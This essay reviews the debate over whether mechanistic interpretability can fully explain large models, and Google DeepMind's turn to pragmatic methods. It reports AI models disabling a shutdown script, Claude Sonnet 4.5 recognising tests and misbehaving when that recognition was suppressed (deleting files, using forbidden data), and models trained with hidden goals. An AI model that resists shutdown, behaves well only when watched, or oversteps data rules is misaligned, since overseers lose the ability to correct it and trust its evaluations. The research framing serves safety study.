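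A weaker answer gives the person plenty of time for each question, so they need to study only the relevant parts of the model. The commenter replied that a perfect answer still requires studying the whole model. Suppose the question is whether a model ever recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. Even if the person studied every circuit that handles medicine and found nothing wrong, they would still have to show that no other part of the model ever changes the result to be certain.

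The weakest answer requires only good informal arguments, which would be more reliable than anything a less ambitious approach could offer. The commenter had once been more optimistic about finding such arguments, but thought that self-repair and negative heads, like those in the Mary-and-John circuit, made them hard to find in practice as well as in theory. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call this goal ambitious rather than pragmatic.

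The objection succeeds against the word "full", and Gao had already allowed that full understanding might be impossible. But the weakest goal is still broader than a partial one, because the person should be able to take up any question about the model, including questions nobody had in mind when the research began. Another commenter gave a reason to want this. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, the model may learn to hide it. A deeper understanding might show what caused the sign, so that they could correct it. The first commenter liked most of the ambitious research and suspected that the two sides disagreed little about what to do.

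A mathematician in the same discussion raised another possibility, that researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the model's behaviour in each one, yet never find a single explanation that covers them all. In the same way, an atlas covers the globe with flat maps, though no single flat map can show all of it without distortion. The regional explanations together might be a complete account, provided that researchers could tell which region an input belongs to and show that the regions include every relevant input.

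Lillicrap and Kording propose that researchers instead explain a network's architecture, loss function and learning rule. These can be written in a few equations, and engineers can use them to build new networks, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already does. As with learning mechanics, though, an auditor could not use such an explanation to learn how a particular trained model behaves.

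Lillicrap and Kording are less optimistic than Simon and colleagues about the comparison with physics. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and the effects of their past soon fade. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects that go back to the animal's birth, and Lillicrap and Kording expect trained networks to be similar. Still, they write that people may eventually understand a network trained to classify images, that someone may prove people cannot, or that only a superhuman AI may manage it. Their argument is strongest against the idea that one person could completely and precisely understand everything a large model does, and much weaker against narrower accounts.

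### The cost of searching for circuits

Even if a short account of a network exists, it may be too hard to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. At a billion sets per second, testing them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Researchers use methods that skip nearly all the sets, but these methods can miss the best one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method of circuit discovery could be both fast and reliable. They used complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of effort have produced none. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists,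 though nobody has proved it.

Adolfi and colleagues studied networks made only of layers of neurons. They asked how hard it is to determine whether such a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network. This problem is NP-hard even for a single input. It is harder still if the circuit must match on every input, because just checking a proposed circuit may mean trying an enormous number of inputs.

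Proofs of this kind build a network in which finding the smallest circuit means solving a problem already known to be hard. For example, it is NP-hard to find the fewest fire stations that would put every house in a town near one. Someone could build a network with one neuron for each possible site and another for each house. A house's neuron is on if at least one nearby site's neuron is on, and the output is on only if every house's neuron is. The smallest circuit that keeps the output on contains all the house neurons and as few site neurons as possible, and those site neurons show where to build the stations. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also solve the fire-station problem quickly.

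Looking only for small circuits or accepting approximate answers does not, in general, make the task tractable. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten neurons from a million, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of these problems stay intractable when features such as the circuit's size are small. Many of the problems also do not admit several standard kinds of approximation. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had earlier reported, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, that explaining cognitive systems by their implementation stays hard, even to approximate, when many other obstacles are removed.

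As an argument against a complete account, the results need three premises:

1. A complete account requires the smallest circuit for each behaviour, or something close to it.
2. No fast method finds these circuits in every network.
3. Trained networks are as hard to search as the hardest networks that anyone could construct.

An account may not need the smallest circuits, and Adolfi and colleagues found that some more modest problems have fast solutions. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. A researcher lists the neurons in any order and imagines deleting them one by one. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so some single deletion must break it. The researcher can find such a deletion by testing the middle of the list and then repeatedly halving the part that still contains one, which takes about 20 tests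 for a million neurons. But the circuit may contain hundreds of thousands of unnecessary neurons, since only one is sure to matter. An account made of such circuits would be nearly useless, so researchers need something between these and the smallest circuits.

The second premise is a theorem, given the standard assumption about NP-hard problems. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that a wide family of questions about why a network gave a particular answer stay in the same complexity class even when explanations have to hold only for inputs that a second network accepts as ordinary. Part of the reason is that the second network might accept every input, which leaves the original problem.

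Nobody has established the third premise, so the argument fails as a proof about real models. The fire-station network was built to be difficult, while training favours some networks over others. Worst-case results have been a poor guide to neural networks before. Theorists have known since the late 1980s that fitting even a three-neuron network to arbitrary data is NP-hard, yet engineers now train networks with many billions of weights, because the data are not arbitrary and the fit need not be perfect. Researchers can also change the networks, as Gao and colleagues did by training language models to have small circuits.

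However, trained networks are not necessarily easy to explain. ARC's network with 432 weights came from ordinary training, and nobody has fully explained it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the work of Adolfi and colleagues and proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The proposal is compatible with their results, since a method that would take impossibly long on some networks may finish quickly on others. Complexity theory shows that finding the best circuits is intractable in general, but leaves open how hard it is for any model that people have trained.

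### Concepts that no person could grasp

An account could be short and easy to find but still impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this possibility by comparing the concepts a machine uses with the concepts people have. People lack some of the machine's concepts but could learn many of these with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien concepts" if they affect the machine's behaviour and no person could ever understand them.

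The argument from alien concepts is:

1. Networks use concepts that people do not have.
2. People could never learn some of these concepts, however good the explanation.
3. Those concepts are important to what the networks do.

If so, no account that people can understand would be complete, whatever it cost to produce.

The first premise is easy to accept. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it uses are often hard for people to understand and give them no biological insight. He also says recent research suggests interpretability can help, so people may be able to understand at least some of these unfamiliar patterns.

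There is also evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions. The study was small, and people already understand chess well, but it shows that experts can learn concepts that are new to them.

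The second premise is difficult to test because an alien concept would look like something nobody has explained yet. For example, Gao and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-4 leave some error however large the dictionary is. That error could come from alien concepts, from ordinary concepts that the method cannot represent, or from noise, and failing to explain it does not show which.

The opposite view is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form, and nobody has yet defined the class of complexity. They call on others to define the terms and then prove or refute the principles, and say that a convincing argument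 against the weak form should make researchers in the field consider changing direction.

Explanatory optimism draws on an idea from computer science, that a universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch suggested that people might be universal explainers in a similar way. But simulating is much easier than explaining. GPT-2 small does about 120 million multiplications to process one word of text. A person with pencil and paper could do them all in nearly 40 years, at ten seconds each. They would get the right probabilities but learn almost nothing about why the model favours a particular next word, such as "Mary". An argument for explanatory optimism therefore has to show more than that people can follow every step.

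The weak principle might also be true but give little reassurance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of variation explained, but an explanation can score high on this measure and still leave out what matters, as it can with the fraction of loss recovered. If alien concepts occur mainly in a model's most advanced abilities, people could understand most of its behaviour but not the part that worries them most.

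Of the four arguments, only this one would make human understanding impossible even with unlimited time and computing power. It also has the least evidence, and there is no more evidence for the strong principle.

### A decade of disappointing results

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue from experience. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reason that:

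1. AI models are complex systems, and scientists do not explain complex systems from their smallest parts upwards.
2. An explanation short enough for people to use would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.
3. More than a decade of expensive research has produced no results that lasted.

They conclude that people planning for AI safety should assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out, and should spend less on it.

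To support the first premise, they point out that meteorologists do not track every molecule in the air, and psychologists rarely explain a person's choices neuron by neuron. They recommend starting from higher-level patterns instead. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one connected with honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

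Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. For example, weather forecasts use equations for how bodies of air move and exchange heat, which describe a mechanism without reference to molecules. Interpretability researchers likewise work with features and attention heads more often than with single weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument if low-level findings cannot be combined into high-level ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list this as a possible limit of the field, though they think researchers could overcome it. They note that physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics.

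In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies more generally that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. He adds that biologists have not given up on understanding those. This argument is a good reason to try, but people did not design the mechanisms inside a trained network, so having built it helps less than one might expect.

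The second premise concerns length. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

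This is the argument from detail with a much stricter limit on length. Nobody expects a paragraph to explain an airliner or a cell, and people who understand those things use many books. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because a complete account would have to list the exceptions to its rules, and an auditor would have to read the list.

For the third premise, Hendrycks and Hiscott review five lines of work:

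| Line of work | Its purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | To show which images excite a neuron | Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to read |
| Saliency maps | To mark the parts of an input that matter most | Some maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network |
| Top examples for a neuron in BERT, a language model | To show what the neuron responds to | The pattern disappeared on a different set of texts |
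| Circuit analysis of the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla | To find the parts that perform one task | It took months, and the parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | To list a model's features | They detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline |

After the last of these results, in March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

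These failures are real, but not all of them are failures to find mechanisms. A saliency map marks parts of the input and is not meant to describe the calculation that follows. The list also omits modular addition, where later researchers have corrected the explanation but kept most of it. Six months after the article, Gao and colleagues published small circuits that took days to understand, while the Chinchilla study took months. However, they found these circuits only in models trained for the purpose.

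Potts also disputes the claim that the field has brought no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus examined an image classifier with a new method and used what they found to build a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design another type of language model. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, including the work that led to better ways of representing word order. The field has been useful by this broad definition, but most of his examples did not need a full account of any mechanism.

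Potts concedes more on safety, where he says he still has no success story. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, all without analysing circuits. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

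A poor record is evidence about cost and the methods tried so far, but it cannot show that something is impossible. Potts points out that neural networks were once a discredited field. Still, a poor record is a fair reason for a funder to ask what has changed.

### Leaving the explanation to machines

AI systems might do the work, which would directly answer the objection about how much labor it requires. It would also help answer the argument from detail, because a machine can keep track of far more than a person can. The complexity results would still apply, since an AI system that searches for circuits faces the same exponential growth, though it might be better at guessing where to look.

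Language models already write short descriptions of the directions in sparse autoencoders, which can number in the millions, too many for people to describe by hand. However, a wrong description can pass an automated test, as Gao and colleagues found with the "don't stop" feature.

Anthropic researchers tested a more independent system in July 2025. They gave an AI agent a model that their colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and look up its active features. It found the goal in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. This is useful for auditing, but the agent was looking for one fact about the model, drew some of its evidence from the model's behaviour, and did not describe how the model works.

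Other researchers train "activation oracles", language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. An oracle may give a correct answer without giving the steps that led to it, so its answers are not mechanistic explanations under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (January 2026) proposes experiments, baselines and ways of evaluating automated tools that would help people correct and control models. Its introduction says that people still do not understand how modern language models work inside.

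Automation also makes Gao's demand for stricter tests more important. A person who proposes a circuit usually has some independent reason to believe in it, but a machine that generates millions of candidates and keeps those with the best scores will also keep any that score well because of a flaw in the test. Researchers have found such flaws in most of their tests, and several conflicting explanations can pass the same test.

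Even with good enough tests, an AI could produce an accurate account of a large model that is too long or too strange for any person to read. The commenter under Gao's post excluded this from "full human understanding" by requiring that the person not simply hand the question to another system. Sharkey and colleagues also describe the benefits of interpretability in terms of what people would become able to do. ARC, however, would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, questions whether human understanding of AI in science is achievable, or even needed.

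A biologist might be content with a machine-readable account, because experiments can test whatever it predicts. An auditor has a harder problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives answers without reasons to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its past accuracy. If one AI reads an account of another and reports that the second is safe, the people in charge are again relying on an oracle, and they have a new reason to trust the second AI only if they already had a good reason to trust the first.

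People can rely on a machine's conclusion without understanding it if it comes with something they can check. A compact proof is an example, because a simple program can verify each step. Gross and colleagues could use proofs because "this network finds the largest of four numbers" is easy to state exactly. "This model will not deceive its users" is much harder to turn into a statement that a program could check.

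## Partial understanding as the goal

Researchers who doubt that anyone will completely explain a large network can still try to understand enough of it to solve a particular problem. In this approach, called pragmatic interpretability, a project ends when the researchers solve their problem or give up on it, even if they still know little about the rest of the network.

The doubts behind pragmatic interpretability predate its name. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that nobody could say clearly what the field's end point would look like, and that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Pragmatic researchers accept much of this. They no longer look for an end point, and they try methods that ignore a model's internals before methods that use them.

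### Google DeepMind's change of course

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a shift over the previous year towards problems that must be solved to get safely from today's models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

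Part of the team's reasoning is that models have become more interesting to study. Researchers had suspected for years that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. They can now study such behaviour directly, along with deception and resistance to shutdown.

The team was also disappointed by its own and others' progress towards full understanding. It lists obstacles such as superposition, self-repair, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and the cost of training models to be interpretable. A newer obstacle is that models now reason at length and act as agents. They sample each token from the model's probabilities, feed it back in, and may use other software, so a circuit that explains the prediction of one token covers one step out of thousands.

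Nanda and his team think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. This directly contradicts the argument that explanations must recover 99% of the loss, whose proponents expect the dangers to be in the tail.

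The announcement is less critical of ambitious work than its reception might suggest. The team claims that reverse engineering is one bet among several, that interpretability can be useful without it, and that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on problems that matter for safety in modern models. It does not claim that reverse engineering is useless or bound to fail, or that people should stop. It admits that it can't easily tell whether too many people work on ambitious projects. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is giving up, and grants that in a strict sense it is. Nanda has been blunter elsewhere. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

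The team's most contentious claim is that ambitious work should be judged like any other research, by whether it helps with some task rather than by whether it lowers an approximation error.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nobody can experiment on models that do not exist yet, so the team works with two goals at once. A "North Star" is a result that would help with future systems, such as being able to stop a model from acting differently in tests. A proxy task is something researchers can measure today that tracks the North Star, such as removing that difference in a current model. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they should choose another task.

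They then try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. In one investigation, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

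Others later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. So the explanation held for Gemini but not for every model, and the team could not investigate the exceptions because those models are closed.

The team also allows projects that start without a task. It advises researchers to explore a promising setting for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. The team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 small as promising settings, because it thinks researchers can too easily spend months there on quirks that larger models don't share.

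Much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability, as the team readily acknowledges. The Gemini study explained a behaviour without using the model's internals. The case the team presents as its best example did use them, but it explained little.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

That case is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic tests its models with invented scenarios in which misbehaving would be easy or tempting, and earlier models sometimes misbehaved. Sonnet 4.5 did so 0% of the time. It was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and often said it was being tested.

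Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. In Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of course, the method is to compare the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user":

v = activations on the test prompt − activations on the real-user prompt

new activations = old activations − α × v

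The steering vector v is a direction that should roughly represent "this is a test", and α sets how strongly the researchers steer the model against it. They apply the second formula while the model works through a scenario. The best vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

The wider results in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document that Anthropic published with the model, varied from test to test:

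| Test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations ("honeypots") | 0% | about 8% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 0% | at most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% |

On the sabotage test, the normal model said it was in a test every time. The few per cent in the last column is one or a few of the 50 trials. That is weak evidence of any change, because a model that misbehaved 6% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not misbehaving in any of 50 trials. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of these scenarios.

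Anthropic also ran longer audits, in which another AI model set up situations and steered the conversation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and could raise its score with user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data out and explained why. When Anthropic suppressed a direction for "fake or suspicious content", it used the data and wrote that this broke the rules. Suppressing the strongest directions increased such behaviour significantly more than suppressing random directions did, so general damage to the model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

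However, the researchers could not be sure what they had changed. In one honeypot, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves in these scenarios. The researchers suggest that steering may have made it take whatever action the scenario offered, or made it reason somewhat worse. A vector might also mix "this is a test" with something about ethics, although the prompts used to produce these vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

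They looked for the same effect without steering, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, ten to each of 100 honeypot prompts. The directions for recognising a test were only slightly more active when the model behaved well, so recognising a test accounts for some of its good behaviour but probably not most of it. Anthropic does not know how the effect works, and points out that it need not involve deception, since thinking about tests might remind the model of its principles. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model, because the steered model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

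Google DeepMind's team concludes that partial understanding was sufficient here. It showed that Anthropic could not take a score of 0% at face value, which is valuable, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use. The model misbehaved 8% of the time under one intervention, while several other vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Nobody has an independent way to tell which vector reveals how the model would behave in a real situation. Anthropic itself writes that even perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and calls for more realistic tests.

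The case is also weaker evidence against elaborate methods than Nanda suggests. He said in his talk that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless here and subtracting one difference in activations had worked.

But in the longer audits, at least two directions each increased several kinds of bad behaviour at once. Of the two that Anthropic names, one came from a pair of contrasting prompts and the other, "fake or suspicious content", came from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers had singled out this second direction because it became more active on honeypots during training.

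### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

The second case is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For the first half of that year, the team mostly tried to reduce the autoencoders' approximation error at a given sparsity. Nanda says he learned little from this, because nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what reducing it further would make possible.

The team then tried using autoencoders for specific jobs. One was to build a probe that classifies text from a model's activations. The team compared two kinds:

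ordinary probe: score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , over all the activations h

sparse probe: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … , over a few autoencoder directions with strengths z

János Kramár and colleagues expected a sparse probe to do better than an ordinary one on data unlike its training data. An ordinary probe can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, such as the typical length of harmful requests, while a probe that uses only a few meaningful directions should have fewer accidental patterns to use. Their update, "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks", reports that this prediction was largely false and that autoencoders did similarly badly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. It mentions one partial exception, a study in which sparse probes seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on purely English data.

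This failure counts against more than one application of autoencoders. If an autoencoder's directions were the variables a network uses, a classifier made from them should have been robust. The failure fits the other evidence that dictionaries are incomplete and that how they divide concepts depends on their size. But a probe tests whether directions are useful for classifying text, not whether the network uses them in its calculations, so the result doesn't show that the directions are meaningless.

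The team still uses autoencoders when it does not know what to look for. For example, researchers studying why models invent facts found some directions that were active only for people and things the model knew about, and others that were active only for those it did not. Strengthening these directions made the model refuse easy questions or make up answers. When researchers already know which concept they want, collecting examples of it and training a probe or a steering vector works better.

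### Detecting most problems by 2027

Dario Amodei has set Anthropic the target of making interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This target lies between partial and complete understanding. It is nearly as broad as a complete account, because the method must find problems nobody has thought of, but it requires much less precision, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining the mechanism. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability and lists Amodei among the names associated with it. It also lists Lee Sharkey, whose work on decomposing weights aims at full mechanisms, so the camps overlap.

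It is hard to know whether a method finds most of a model's problems, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Researchers can instead test the method on problems they planted. Sam Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Google DeepMind's team admires the work but notes that the searchers had training data in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions were essentially a clever text search. Even if planted problems were perfectly realistic, a method that found nine out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

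Developers who detect bad behaviour also need to explain it. Nanda imagines developers catching a model putting a security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming or confused, and he expects no proper response unless someone can show what happened and why. The Gemini investigation was a mild case, in which the alarming behaviour had an innocent explanation.

### Scores and explanations

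A common objection to proxy tasks is that researchers will learn to raise the score without getting closer to the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of course, identifies this as the risk that runs through the whole framework. The team's own example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such confessions but miss any careful deception. The team advises researchers to keep attacking their own tasks and to replace any that drift from the goal.

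In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that work on a model's internals is slower and more complicated than work that ignores them, yet pragmatic researchers must compare the two on the same score. Only the higher-scoring work survives, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. His example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in plain language. The method may be useful, but the descriptions can include thoughts that the activations do not contain, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. He wants researchers to commit either to understanding or to the score.

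The team proposes using tasks to test understanding. In one project, researchers suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use abilities it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. They let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning-trained model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The test could easily have failed, so the result is good evidence for the explanation.

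That reply is convincing for projects of this kind, but it doesn't cover research whose benefits come late. By the team's standard, the account of modular addition deserves little credit, as does most of what ambitious researchers reported in 2026, such as explanations of single weights in sparse models and ARC's analyses of tiny networks. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, and they list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

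### Methods that may stop working

Partial methods may also fail on later systems. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is an example, since Anthropic's tests had given informative results on earlier models. Leo Gao argues for full understanding partly for this reason.

A commenter on the announcement raised the same worry about another simple technique, in which researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works very well for extracting secrets, but the commenter suspects that it works because current models do not resist it. He would rather test methods on models that researchers have deliberately made aware of the trick. The team replied that such models are good for testing one specific prediction, but a real model that shows the behaviour on its own is a better guide where one exists.

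The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and adds that much ambitious work would not carry over to a different kind of system either. Both points are reasonable, but they don't address the risk that a method fails without anyone noticing. Researchers can check whether a steered model still mentions tests, but Anthropic found a scenario in which the model never mentioned a test and steering still changed its behaviour. A future model might still recognise tests without showing any visible sign of it.

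### Discoveries that nobody planned

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, responded to the announcement in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). Bau thinks AI gives people their first chance to take apart a second example of thought, and that they should do so even with no practical reason. His example is Galileo's telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which Bau calls pragmatic glassmaking. Galileo used their glass to improve the new Dutch spyglass from a magnification of three to twenty, and the Venetian senate, impressed by its military potential, doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and saw moons around Jupiter.

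Richard, a commenter on the announcement, put the objection more sharply. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effect of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would be useful within ten years.

Galileo's story supports both sides. Practical work on lenses gave him his instrument, and a reader persuaded Bau to add that Galileo wanted evidence about whether the Earth moves and was not idly curious. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. Another commenter added that open-ended curiosity drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

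The strongest evidence for Bau's view is in the announcement itself. Its authors consider Lindsey's team unusually successful, and that team starts from a question and experiments freely. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on a related project spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction that represented the model's usual character. The authors concede that this project might have made no progress if it had used a proxy task from the start. They attribute such successes partly to early access to new models and to unusually good judgement, and do not expect most researchers to have either.

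### What counts as enough

In pragmatic interpretability, understanding is enough when it solves the problem, so whoever chooses the problem also decides how much understanding is enough. At present researchers usually choose it, and they often work for the company that built the model. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic found the steered model no worse than the company's earlier models and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. This standard is relative, and a more capable model could do more harm while misbehaving at the same rate. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, was more guarded. It could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests (Fortune, 2025).

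In the exchange under the announcement, Rohin Shah and Richard set very different standards. Shah argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, studying how it reasons and similar work could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could know in advance that it would. Richard wants research that, if it succeeds, lets people know beforehand. A developer who can watch a system and correct it after small failures may accept Shah's standard. If the first failure could be irreversible, people need to know whether the system is safe before they switch it on, and no one has yet shown that partial methods can establish this.

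Bau also wants interpretability to help people keep up with what AI systems know, as when grandmasters learned new ideas from a chess program. He thinks this matters more than catching deceptive models. Steering vectors and probes can make a model safer without teaching anyone anything, so they would not be enough for this purpose, however well they worked.
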